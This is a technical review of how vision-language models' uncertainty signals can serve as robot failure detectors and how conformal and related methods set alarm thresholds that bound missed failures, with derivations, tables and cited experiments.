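Token probabilities did better than agreement on both measures in every row when the model answered without reasoning, but agreement did better in every case when the model reasoned first. An experiment supports the explanation that the final answer merely copies the reasoning. On general-knowledge questions where the reasoning mentioned the answer, masking those mentions raised the token score's PRR from 0.141 to 0.475, compared with 0.210 when the same number of random tokens were masked.

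The pet-breed rows may be the most relevant to robots, because recognising a breed, like checking whether a peg is seated, depends on fine visual detail. In those rows, reasoning lowered accuracy and halved the PRR of agreement. The excellent result on maths comes from problems where different lines of reasoning lead to different answers.

Huy and colleagues compared sampling with confidence that the model states outright. On one set of everyday visual questions, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers ranged over five VLMs as follows:

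- average token probability: 0.51 to 0.63
- stated confidence: 0.58 to 0.70
- semantic entropy: 0.62 to 0.78
- their own method, which adds image noise and measures how far apart the answers' meanings are: 0.72 to 0.80

On photos chosen to mislead, semantic entropy's score fell to 0.535 for Qwen2.5-VL, close to chance, while the paper's method reached 0.650. For Gemma 3, the gain was negligible (0.660 to 0.665). Entropy is not a probability, so its calibration error can't be measured until someone fits a curve that converts it to one.

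The three signals don't always rank in the same order. In text-only tests of reasoning models, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidence beat agreement at equal numbers of samples. Combining the stated confidence from eight runs raised its AUROC on maths from 0.713 to 0.814. The combined score can also take finer values than a simple count of matching answers. But *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found cases where repeated sampling worsened calibration, possibly because a few stray answers lowered a confidence that had been about right. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that which signal appears best can change with the measurement method, even when the answers stay the same.

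A high AUROC may also have a trivial cause. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty scores separate poor photos from clear ones. For Gemma 4 12B, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.77, but answer length alone reached 0.87, largely because the model refused to answer for 71% of the poor photos.

None of these comparisons uses robot recordings, and the robot studies cover only parts of the question. VISOR and Farooq et al. took confidence from class or token probabilities. *SAFE* measured disagreement between a policy's sampled actions, not between a judge's verdicts. The missing test would compare all three signals on the same robot attempts and report AUROC for failures against successes and the calibration error of the failure score.

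Engineers can run a small version of this test on their own labelled attempts. The most informative number is the share of known failures for which every sampled answer is "success". If that happens for 12 of 100 failures, no agreement threshold can catch those 12 without flagging every attempt.

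## Setting a threshold that bounds the miss rate

Token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between answers can all supply a failure score, but not the threshold at which it should trigger the alarm. Given an agreed limit on missed failures, conformal prediction can find a suitable threshold from the scores of past failures. It works with any score, even a poor one, and the proof takes only a few lines.

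### The recipe

Let α be the highest acceptable miss rate.

1. Collect *n* attempts that truly failed and that played no part in training or choosing the score. These failures are the calibration set.
2. Compute the failure score of each one and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute *k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋, the whole part of α(*n* + 1).
4. Set the threshold *t* to the *k*-th smallest score.
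5. Raise an alarm for every new attempt that scores *t* or higher.

Successful attempts are not used to set the threshold. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* gives the same formula for safety filters, where the calibration scores come from unsafe actions and a miss means that the filter accepts an unsafe action. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) likewise uses trajectories that became unsafe to set the threshold for alerting a pilot.

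Suppose nine failures have the scores 0.08, 0.15, 0.31, 0.44, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71, 0.83 and 0.95, and the limit on the miss rate is 20%. Then α(*n* + 1) = 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.15.

### A proof by ranks

When a tenth failure happens, the alarm misses it only if its score is below 0.15, which would make that score the lowest or second-lowest of the ten. If the new failure is the same kind of event as the other nine, its score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest, so the chance of a miss is 2 in 10.

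The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but independence isn't required.

For the general proof, let *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ be the calibration scores and *S*ₙ₊₁ the score of a new failure. Suppose first that no two scores are equal. Let *R* be the rank of *S*ₙ₊₁ among all *n* + 1 scores, counting from the lowest.

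- The alarm misses the new failure when *S*ₙ₊₁ < *t*. Since *t* is the *k*-th smallest calibration score, this happens exactly when at most *k* − 1 calibration scores lie below *S*ₙ₊₁, which means *R* ≤ *k*.
- By exchangeability, *R* takes each of the values 1, 2, …, *n* + 1 with probability 1/(*n* + 1).
- So P(miss) = *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at most α because *k* is at most α(*n* + 1).

This probability is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new failure, so the threshold from one particular calibration set can have a higher miss rate.

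Ties can only lower the chance of a miss. If we order equal scores at random, all *n* + 1 ranks are equally likely again. A score strictly below *t* still has at most *k* − 1 calibration scores at or below it, so a miss still requires *R* ≤ *k*. But some failures with a rank of *k* or less now score exactly *t* and raise the alarm, so P(miss) ≤ *k*/(*n* + 1). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that the miss rate is below this bound by at most the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores.

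If every failure scores 0, the threshold is 0, and a rule that flagged only scores above the threshold would miss every failure. With "or higher" in step 5, the detector catches them all but also flags every success, which is the same all-or-nothing choice that saturated token probabilities can force.

### How many failures it takes

With 30 calibration failures, the calculation goes as follows:

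| Limit α | α × 31 | *k* | Threshold | Bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.1 | 3 | third-lowest score | 3/31 = 9.7% |
| 0.05 | 1.55 | 1 | lowest score | 1/31 = 3.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0 | none | 0%, by flagging everything |

The bound can only be a multiple of 1/31, so rounding down makes the 5% alarm stricter than the user asked for. With 39 failures, *k* would be 2 and the bound exactly 5%. A threshold set at the lowest score depends on a single attempt. If the VLM gives one of the 30 failures a score of 0.01, the detector will flag every new attempt that scores 0.01 or more.

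The conformal threshold leaves only two of the 30 calibration failures below it, although 10% of 30 is three. Leaving three below would put the threshold at the fourth-lowest score, and by the same proof, a new failure would then be missed with probability 4/31, or 12.9%. The lower conformal threshold makes up for having been chosen on those same failures.

For the method to give a usable threshold, *k* must be at least 1, which requires

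*n* ≥ 1/α − 1

Only failures count towards *n*, so the number of attempts needed to collect them can be large.

| Limit α | Fewest failures | Attempts needed on average if 5% fail | Attempts needed on average if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 180 | 900 |
| 5% | 19 | 380 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,980 | 9,900 |

With fewer failures than this, *k* is 0, and no calibration score is low enough to serve as the threshold. The detector can then guarantee that it stays within the miss-rate limit only by raising an alarm every time. Better scores don't solve this. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proved that if a rule uses only the order of the scores and assumes nothing about their distribution, its false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (*n* + 1)α. With nine failures and a 5% limit, that is 50%. The detector can reach this figure by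 tossing a coin for each attempt. On heads, it raises an alarm regardless of the score. On tails, it uses the lowest of the nine scores as the threshold, which misses 10% of failures. The overall miss rate is then 5%, but half of all successes trigger an alarm even if the score separates them perfectly from failures. Accepting a 10% limit or collecting ten more failures would usually be more sensible.

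Good results can take more failures than the minimum. Luo and colleagues found that about 1.5/α − 1 failures were enough in practice, which is 29 for a 5% limit on the miss rate.

### Prediction sets

Textbooks usually present conformal prediction as a way to build a prediction set, the set of labels that the method cannot rule out for a new case. The alarm threshold is half of such a method because it determines only whether the set includes "failure". An attempt that scores *t* or higher could plausibly be a failure, so its set includes that label, and an attempt that scores below *t* has the label ruled out. A miss is a true failure that scores below *t*, which means its set excludes the correct label.

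The second threshold is the ⌊α(*m* + 1)⌋-th highest failure score among *m* held-out successes. The set includes "success" for every score at or below this threshold. By the same proof with the order reversed, the method rules out "success" for at most a share α of successes, on average.

Suppose the failures give a threshold of 0.30 and the successes give 0.55. A score of 0.2 gets the set {success}, 0.7 gets {failure}, and 0.4 gets both labels. With a better scoring function, the failures can give 0.55 and the successes 0.30. A score of 0.4 then gets an empty set, because it is unusually low for a failure and unusually high for a success.

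To keep the miss rate within its bound, the alarm has to go off whenever the set includes "failure", even if the set contains both labels. Some systems send these ambiguous cases to a person instead, and then the bound holds only if the person catches the failures among them. The bound already counts failures with empty sets as misses, so having a person review those cases can only help.

Many papers express the same threshold using a nonconformity score, which is higher when a label fits the case worse. They set the threshold at the ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉-th smallest score. For the label "failure", the score can be 1 − *S*. With 30 failures and α = 0.10, the formula gives the 28th-smallest value of 1 − *S*, which belongs to the attempt with the third-smallest *S*. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses this form to decide when a robot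 should abandon its planned motion because it might cause a spill.

The result can also take the form of a p-value, which *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* proposes showing to the pilot:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration failures that score no higher than the new attempt) / (*n* + 1)

The alarm goes off when *p* > α, which gives the same alarms as the threshold. In the example with nine failures, four score 0.50 or lower, so a new attempt that scores 0.50 has *p* = 5/10 = 0.5. This means only that 0.50 is an ordinary score for a failure. It does not mean that the attempt has a 50% chance of failing, because 0.50 might be an ordinary score for a success too.

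### Why failures need their own threshold

The method above handles each label separately, so its guarantee is label-conditional:

P(set includes "failure" | the attempt failed) ≥ 1 − α

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) calls this the classwise procedure. It is a special case of Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides the cases into groups and calibrates each group separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues justify discarding the successes by proving that if all the cases are exchangeable, the failures among them are too.

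Ordinary conformal prediction pools all the cases and guarantees only marginal coverage:

P(set includes the true label) ≥ 1 − α

A marginal guarantee is much weaker when failures are rare. If 50 of 1,000 cases are failures, a judge that always answers "success" misses every failure but is still right 95% of the time, which satisfies a 95% marginal guarantee.

Pooling successes and failures can produce a threshold that misses every failure, even when the score separates the two perfectly. Suppose that in those 1,000 cases every success scores below 0.3 and every failure scores between 0.4 and 0.6. The nonconformity score of the true label is *S* for a success and 1 − *S* for a failure. For 90% coverage, the pooled method sets its cutoff at the 901st-smallest of the 1,000 values. The 950 successes all have values below 0.3, so the cutoff is also below 0.3. A set therefore includes "failure"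 only when the score is above 0.7, and no failure scores that high. The sets still include the true label in about 90% of cases, but all of those cases are successes, and an alarm based on the sets misses every failure. A threshold set from the 50 failures alone would be their fifth-lowest score, which is at least 0.4. It would miss about 10% of failures and flag no successes.

The problem is common in real data. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, compared the two methods on 15 public datasets with a rare class, such as fraud or disease, and a coverage target of 90%. Averaged over seven kinds of model, the sets included the correct label for only 30.5% of rare cases with the pooled method and 92.2% with separate thresholds. The widest gap they describe is for failures of a truck's air-pressure system, which make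 up 1.7% of that dataset. With gradient-boosted models, the sets included the correct label for 0.8% of these failures with pooling and 89.8% with separate thresholds. (The average for a finite test can fall slightly short of the target.) Separate thresholds also raised the share of cases whose sets contained both labels or neither, from 12.5% to 38.3%. The datasets are tables of numbers, but the arithmetic of rare classes is the same for robot videos.

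A label-conditional guarantee can also cover the wrong label. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists four earlier failure detectors, including SAFE, that bound false alarms but not misses. Its own method bounds both. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates only on successes. For each task, it sets the threshold at the highest score seen in 19 successful runs, for α = 0.05. This keeps false alarms to about 5% on average, but the detector could miss any number of failures. Bounding misses would instead mean setting the threshold at the lowest of 19 failure scores. When a paper describes a robot monitor as "conformally calibrated", it is worth checking which cases went into the calibration set.

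Mondrian calibration can also divide failures into groups, such as dropped objects and badly seated parts. This would be useful for VLMs, since most FailBench detectors were close to chance on assembly. If one failure in ten is an assembly failure, a detector with a single threshold could miss all of them and still keep its overall miss rate at 10%. But each group needs at least 1/α − 1 failures of its own, so a 5% limit for each of six tasks requires at least 114 failures.

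### Tests on driver warnings and robot grasps

Luo and colleagues tested label-conditional calibration on two robotics problems, neither of which involved a VLM. Their scores measure safety, so their alarm goes off on low scores instead of high ones.

The first test was a warning system for drivers. The existing model Trajectron++ predicted how nearby road users would move. The score was the predicted distance to the driver's car, adjusted so that anything in the car's direction of travel counted as closer. A situation was unsafe if the true distance, measured the same way, later fell below a set limit. The test used two real driving datasets, with only 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration from nuScenes and about 50 from Lyft. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the proven bound and came within one or two percentage points of the target. On nuScenes,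 the false-alarm rate was well below 1%.

The second test concerned a robot arm with a two-jawed gripper picking up simulated objects. A neural network called GQ-CNN estimated the probability that a proposed grasp would pick up and carry the object, and that probability was the score. Again averaged over 100 splits, the results were:

| Target miss rate | Measured miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
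| 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% |

Luo and colleagues then made the score worse on purpose by mixing in random numbers. With 25% noise, the miss rate stayed within its bound, but false alarms became more common. With 50% noise, false alarms were more common still. When they replaced the score entirely with random numbers, the miss rate was still within its bound, but the false-alarm rate was between 90% and 95%.

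The proof predicts this result. A random score is as likely to cross the threshold for a success as for a failure, so a detector that uses random scores and catches 95% of failures will also flag about 95% of successes. Since random scores can meet the miss-rate target, a measured miss rate close to that target is no evidence that a VLM can recognise failure, and only the false-alarm rate can show whether it does.

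*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on camera images from a simulated quadcopter, which a neural network had to steer through a gate. One person watched 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed about to miss the gate. The score compared the current image with images from the moments when the person stopped a flight and with images from safe flights. The researchers built the warning system using 30 of the stopped flights and tested it on the remaining flights. Over 20 random splits of this kind, the average miss rate was below the target for all four image representations they tried, but the false-alarm rate varied between them.

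In both studies, the robot failures used for calibration and testing came from random splits of one dataset, so they were exchangeable by design. The experiments confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they can't show how often those assumptions hold when a robot is in use.

### What the proof assumes

The proof has four premises, and a real robot can violate any of them.

1. **The new failure is exchangeable with the calibration failures.** In practice, this means that both come from the same mixture of robots, tasks, cameras and control policies. Luo and colleagues took only one trajectory from each driving scene, because trajectories in the same scene resemble each other. The premise concerns only failures. If successes start to look different, the false-alarm rate may change, but the bound on misses still holds. It also holds if failures become rarer or more common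 without changing in kind. Luo and colleagues checked this by deleting safe examples from the calibration data, which made little difference to the results.

2. **The labels are correct.** The two possible labelling errors have different effects. A success that someone labels as a failure will usually have a low score, which can lower the threshold and cause more false alarms. A failure that someone labels as a success drops out of the calibration set. If the failures that fool people also tend to fool the VLM, the set loses its lowest scores, the threshold ends up too high, and the detector misses more failures than the bound allows.

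3. **The score is fixed beforehand.** For a VLM, the score includes the model version, the prompt, the choice of frames, the number of sampled answers and any rescaling. An engineer who tries five prompts on the calibration failures and keeps the best one needs a new set of failures for the threshold. Feldman and colleagues avoid setting failures aside, but only because their score measures the distance to the nearest known failure, for which they prove that the same failures can serve both purposes. With 25 failures, they could guarantee a miss rate as low as 1/26, or 3.8%. The standard classifiers that they used for comparison needed 15 of the 25 for training. That left ten for calibration and a lowest possible guarantee of 1/11, or 9.1%.

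4. **There is one decision per case.** Each calibration failure contributes one score, and the proof concerns one comparison with the threshold. For a finished attempt, this is simple: one video, one score, one verdict. For longer runs, someone has to decide which moment counts. Feldman and colleagues used the moment when the person stopped the flight, and the spill study used the sequence of actions that led to the spill. An alarm that checks the robot every second makes many comparisons per attempt, so its calibration has to take that into account.

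The bound on misses does not require a calibrated VLM, because the proof uses only the rank of a failure's score among the scores of other failures and never treats the score as a probability. The bound holds even if the VLM is badly overconfident or assigns a 10% chance of failure to attempts that fail half the time.

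## What the guarantee averages over

The conformal bound on missed failures is a marginal guarantee, meaning it holds on average over calibration sets and new failures. But a robotics team has only one calibration set, and its robot may encounter the same few scenes every day. Either can push the team's miss rate well above the average.

### One calibration set, one miss rate

Once a team sets its threshold, that threshold has a fixed but unknown true miss rate *M*, the share of all future failures that would score below it. If the calibration set happened to contain mostly obvious failures, the threshold is too high, and *M* stays too high until someone recalibrates.

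The distribution of *M* over possible calibration sets is known exactly if the failures are independent and the scores are continuous, so that no two are equal. Replace each calibration score by the share of all failures that score below it. Whatever the original scores looked like, these shares are uniform between 0 and 1. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest of *n* scores, so *M* is the *k*-th smallest of *n* uniform numbers, which has a Beta distribution:

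*M* ~ Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*)

The Beta distribution's mean is *k*/(*n* + 1), the same value as in the rank proof. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, connects the result to much older statistical work on tolerance regions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the Beta distribution is still a worst case when scores can tie, as saturated VLM scores do.

The chance of a bad threshold is a short sum. *M* exceeds a value *x* when fewer than *k* of the *n* calibration failures fall in the lowest-scoring share *x* of all failures, so

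P(*M* > *x*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *x*ʲ × (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* = 0, …, *k* − 1,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* of the *n* failures. With 30 failures and a 10% limit, *k* is 3, and the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 15% is

0.85³⁰ + 30 × 0.15 × 0.85²⁹ + 435 × 0.15² × 0.85²⁸ = 0.008 + 0.040 + 0.103 = 0.151

About 15% of teams that follow the procedure correctly get a threshold that misses more than 15% of failures. In 4% of cases, the threshold misses more than 20%.

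A larger calibration set makes large excesses rarer, but it doesn't make the threshold less likely to exceed the limit:

| Calibration failures | *k* for a 10% limit | Average miss rate | Chance that *M* exceeds 10% | Chance that *M* exceeds 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 9.7% | 41% | 15% |
| 99 | 10 | 10.0% | 46% | 6% |
| 299 | 30 | 10.0% | 48% | 0.5% |

Luo and colleagues averaged over random splits in their tests on driver warnings and grasps, which checks the mean of this distribution but does not show its spread.

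Vovk also gives a bound that doesn't require the sum. With confidence 1 − δ, the miss rate is at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)). *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) quotes the same bound. The bound is very loose for small calibration sets. With 30 failures, a 10% limit and 95% confidence, it gives 32%, while the exact sum gives 19.5%.

Like the rank proof, all this assumes a score fixed in advance. Some conformal methods use the same cases to build the score and set the threshold. According to *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), controlling the result for a single dataset with these methods requires an extra assumption of stability, roughly that removing one case barely changes the fitted model.

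### A limit that holds with stated confidence

A team with one calibration set may prefer a stronger guarantee: the true miss rate is at most α, with confidence 1 − δ. In symbols,

P(*M* ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the chance of drawing a calibration set that gives a bad threshold, not the chance of missing a particular failure.

The simplest way to get this guarantee is to raise an alarm whenever a score is at or above the lowest score among the *n* calibration failures. The true miss rate then exceeds α only if none of those *n* failures came from the lowest-scoring fraction α of all failures, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, 29 calibration failures are enough to limit the miss rate to 10%, since 0.9²⁹ = 0.047, and a 5% limit needs 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048.

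| Limit α | Fewest failures, marginal guarantee | Fewest failures, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

Above the minimum, the stronger guarantee still requires a lower threshold, which produces more false alarms. With 99 failures and a 10% limit, the threshold can be the tenth-lowest score under the marginal guarantee, but only the fifth-lowest with 95% confidence. The average miss rate is then 5%, half the limit. With 299 failures, 95% confidence allows the 22nd-lowest score, and the average miss rate is closer to the limit, at 7.3%.

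Which guarantee makes sense depends on how many thresholds there are. A company that calibrates a thousand robots separately, each on its own failures, can reasonably care about the average, since lucky and unlucky thresholds balance out across the fleet. A hospital with one robot has only one threshold, so if it is unlucky, no others offset it.

### Which methods give which guarantee

Several methods set thresholds from held-out data, but their names do not indicate which guarantee each provides. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) sorts most of them by type of guarantee.

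| Method | What it bounds | Guarantee over calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | Chance of a miss | On average |
| Conformal risk control | Average of a graded loss | On average |
| Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm | Miss rate | With confidence 1 − δ |
| Learn Then Test | Almost any error rate, or several at once | With confidence 1 − δ |
| PAC-Bayes | Error of a trained predictor | With confidence 1 − δ |

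**The Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm** applies the binomial sum to any classifier that outputs a score. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, designed it for problems such as cancer diagnosis, where one kind of error matters more. For a failure alarm, it works like this:

1. Split the known failures at random into two halves, and train the score on one half plus the successes.
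2. Score the other half and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank *k*, compute the binomial sum above with *x* = α.
4. Set the threshold at the score with the largest *k* whose sum is at most δ.

An off-the-shelf VLM needs no training, so all the failures can go into step 2.

In a simulation with 1,000 datasets, Tong and colleagues first tried the obvious method, a threshold that kept the error within the sample at or below 5%. The true error was above 5% for about half of the datasets, and cross-validation did no better. The umbrella algorithm kept it below 5% in at least 95% of them. They also tried the method on historical data in which only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a state-led mass killing. With so few cases, their best model could support a miss rate of at most 20%, with 90% confidence, if users would accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other observations.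 (Readers who consult the paper should note that its discussion swaps two sample sizes. The 29 belongs to a 10% limit with 95% confidence.)

For each candidate threshold, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) starts from the hypothesis that the error rate is above α, and accepts the threshold only if the calibration data make that hypothesis implausible. For a miss rate, the p-value is the chance of seeing that many misses or fewer among *n* failures if the true rate were α. With 30 failures and a 10% limit, a threshold that misses none has a p-value of 0.9³⁰ = 0.042 and passes at δ = 0.05. A threshold that misses one has a p-value of 0.18 and does not pass.

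Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 candidates, even a threshold with no misses would then need 73 calibration failures to pass. A better remedy for an alarm is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, from most to least cautious, and stop at the first one that doesn't pass. This method doesn't divide δ, so 29 failures are enough again. The order must be chosen without looking at the calibration data.

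Learn Then Test's extra complexity is worthwhile when raising the threshold can either increase or decrease the error being controlled, such as the share of alarms that are false. The method can also look for a threshold that keeps both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate within limits, though it may find none.

**Conformal risk control** handles errors that come in degrees. Suppose a video contains four failed steps and the detector flags three. Calling the whole video a miss or a catch loses information, while a loss of 0.25 keeps it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious setting for which

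(sum of the *n* calibration losses + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *B* is the largest possible loss. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. If the only losses are 0 for a catch and 1 for a miss, the condition allows at most α(*n* + 1) − 1 misses in the calibration set, which gives the ordinary conformal threshold. In a test on images of gut polyps, where the loss was the share of polyp pixels missed and the limit was 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. This guarantee is therefore also an average, and single splits can exceed the limit.

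The guarantee requires that the loss never rise as the detector becomes more cautious. Without that condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to *B* for any α. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes the condition for procedures whose chosen setting is stable.

The two guarantees are easy to confuse. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026), for example, deletes doubtful claims from a VLM's description of an image so that few of the remaining claims are false. The paper calls this conformal risk control, but the method uses Learn Then Test and gives a high-confidence guarantee. Its loss is the share of remaining claims that are false, which can rise when a true claim is deleted. With 400 calibration prompts and up to 20,000 candidate thresholds, correcting for the number of thresholds turned a target of 10% into a guarantee of 17%.

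### PAC-Bayes bounds for a drone and a gripper

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, criticised conformal alarms for bounding only the average error across training sets. Their toy example was a robot that fails when the sum of two quantities, only one of which it can observe, exceeds a limit. With a 5% target, the conformal predictors met the bound on average, but their error varied so much between training sets that many individual predictors exceeded it.

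Their alternative, PAC-Bayes, bounds the error of a predictor while training it. The method starts from a probability distribution over possible networks, the prior, which must not depend on the *N* training environments used for the bound. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior. With confidence 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√*N*/δ)) / (2*N*)],

where KL measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. A network that has to change a lot to fit the data pays for it with a looser bound. Farid and colleagues also derive a version that bounds misses and false alarms separately, because a predictor trained on total error can simply ignore rare failures.

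The predictors were trained on depth images from a drone flying among obstacles, using 10,000 simulated environments for the prior and 10,000 more for the bound. The table shows the share of attempts that the predictor got wrong, counting both missed failures and false alarms.

| Obstacles | Bound | Measured in simulation | Measured on the real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed at random | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
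| Hidden behind others | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |

The bounds are close to the simulated errors. On the real drone, the predictor caught all 11 failures, but a sample that small is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 24%.

The criticism of conformal prediction is correct for the usual threshold but overstated in general. Farid and colleagues describe reducing the share of bad conformal predictors as non-trivial, but for a score fixed in advance, lowering *k* is enough, and one binomial sum determines how low it must be. A team with an off-the-shelf VLM and 59 failures can get a 5% limit with 95% confidence without training anything. PAC-Bayes is more useful when the team wants to train the predictor and bound its error with the same data, but the slack in its bound shrinks more slowly, roughly with 1/√*N*, compared with 1/*N* for the average conformal bound.

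### Fire alarms over 200 splits

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, applied the conformal recipe to two small object detectors, using 4,306 photographs with and without fire or smoke. Neither detector is a VLM, but the alarm has the same form. Each image gets one score, and a single threshold is set from the images that show fire or smoke. Each of 200 random splits used half the images for calibration and half for testing.

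The study tested three scoring methods at limits of 10%, 5% and 1%. In all 18 combinations of detector, score and limit, the average miss rate was at or below the limit. The rate varied between splits with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so a single split could land slightly above the limit. Part of that variation comes from testing on a finite number of images. The number of misses in a test set follows a binomial distribution whose rate is drawn from the Beta distribution, so miss rates measured on small test sets vary more than *M* does.

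The fixed thresholds in common use did much worse. At 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images and the other 8.4%. For a 5% limit, the typical conformal thresholds were 0.277 and 0.420. A replacement detector therefore needs its own threshold, even if it was trained for the same job.

### Why no useful alarm has a bound for every input

A threshold with a true miss rate of exactly 10% can still miss more than 10% of failures in some kinds of scene and less in others. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients. The predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients.

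A better guarantee would be that the alarm misses at most 10% of failures for every possible video. Vovk proves that, without further assumptions, an alarm with this guarantee is useless because it must go off with probability at least 90% on almost any video that has no chance of recurring exactly, whether or not the robot failed.

The reason is that a finite calibration set gives almost no information about one exact video. Suppose two worlds differ only in a tiny set of videos around the one in question. The robot succeeds in all of these videos in the first world and fails in all of them in the second. If the set is small enough, the calibration data will almost never include any of these videos, so the alarm must behave nearly the same way in both worlds. In the second world, it has to go off on these videos at least 90% of the time to keep its guarantee. It therefore goes off about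 that often on them in the first world too, where every one of those alarms is false.

Assumptions can rule out such pairs of worlds. For example, if the chance of failure changes only gradually between similar videos, then failures in similar scenes help estimate the chance of failure in a new one, and the bound for each input can become approximately right as data accumulate. But a team can't verify this assumption from the calibration set alone. The assumption is also doubtful when a robot is close to touching an object, because a two-millimetre gap can separate success from failure.

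### Guarantees for groups

The impossibility result does not apply to categories that recur, such as "inserting a peg", so setting a separate threshold for each category (Mondrian calibration) can still bound its miss rate. The categories must be chosen in advance, and Vovk suggests avoiding ones with fewer than about 100 cases.

If a single threshold limits the overall miss rate to α, the miss rate for a type of failure that makes up a share *g* of all failures can still be as high as α/*g*, or 100% if *g* is smaller than α. For example, a detector with an overall limit of 10% can miss half of the failures of a type that makes up a fifth of the total.

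Sandireddy's fire alarm shows a mild version. With the simplest score and a 5% limit, the two detectors caught these shares of each kind of image:

| Image shows | YOLOv8n | YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and smoke | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Fire only | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| Smoke only | 91.8% | 91.4% |

The overall target was met only because the images with visible flames made up for those without. Smoke without flames is often the first sign of a fire, so the alarm performs worst when an early warning would help most. A VLM that judges robots could fall much further short of its target on assembly tasks.

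Separate thresholds require more failures per task if they must all hold with high confidence. Suppose a robot does six tasks, and each gets a threshold at the lowest of 29 failure scores. Each threshold has a 4.7% chance of an error rate above the 10% limit, so there is a 25% chance that at least one of the six exceeds it. To be 95% confident in all six at once, the team can divide δ by six, which raises the requirement to 46 failures per task, or 276 in total.

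Barber and colleagues point out a crude way to protect every sufficiently large group when nobody knows which groups matter. If the overall miss rate is at most α × *g*, then no group that makes up at least a share *g* of failures can have a miss rate above α, because its misses alone would push the overall rate above α × *g*. Protecting every group that makes up at least a tenth of failures at a 10% limit takes an overall limit of 1%. The marginal guarantee then needs at least 99 failures, and the threshold will be very low. For predictions of a number, Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better without further assumptions. It is usually more practical to name a few groups that plausibly differ, such as contact and non-contact failures, and collect enough failures for each.

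### A driving monitor that adapts to the scene

An alarm can also adapt its threshold to the scene, even though it can't guarantee a miss rate for each scene. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) presents one such method, Split Label-Localized Conformal Prediction (SLLCP). A VLM receives the front view from a simulated car, with the planned path drawn on it, and judges whether the path is safe. A path counts as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds causes a collision.

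The method uses two separate sets of labelled frames. The first set serves to build a score and a rough threshold for each scene:

1. A linear probe reads the VLM's hidden state just before the answer and outputs a probability *p* that the path is unsafe. The VLM itself is not retrained.
2. A program compresses each hidden state to a point on a two-dimensional map, where similar scenes should lie close together.
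3. For a new frame *x*, each known unsafe frame gets a weight that falls exponentially with its distance from *x* on the map. The local quantile *q*(*x*) is the value of 1 − *p* that 90% of the unsafe frames, by weight, do not exceed.

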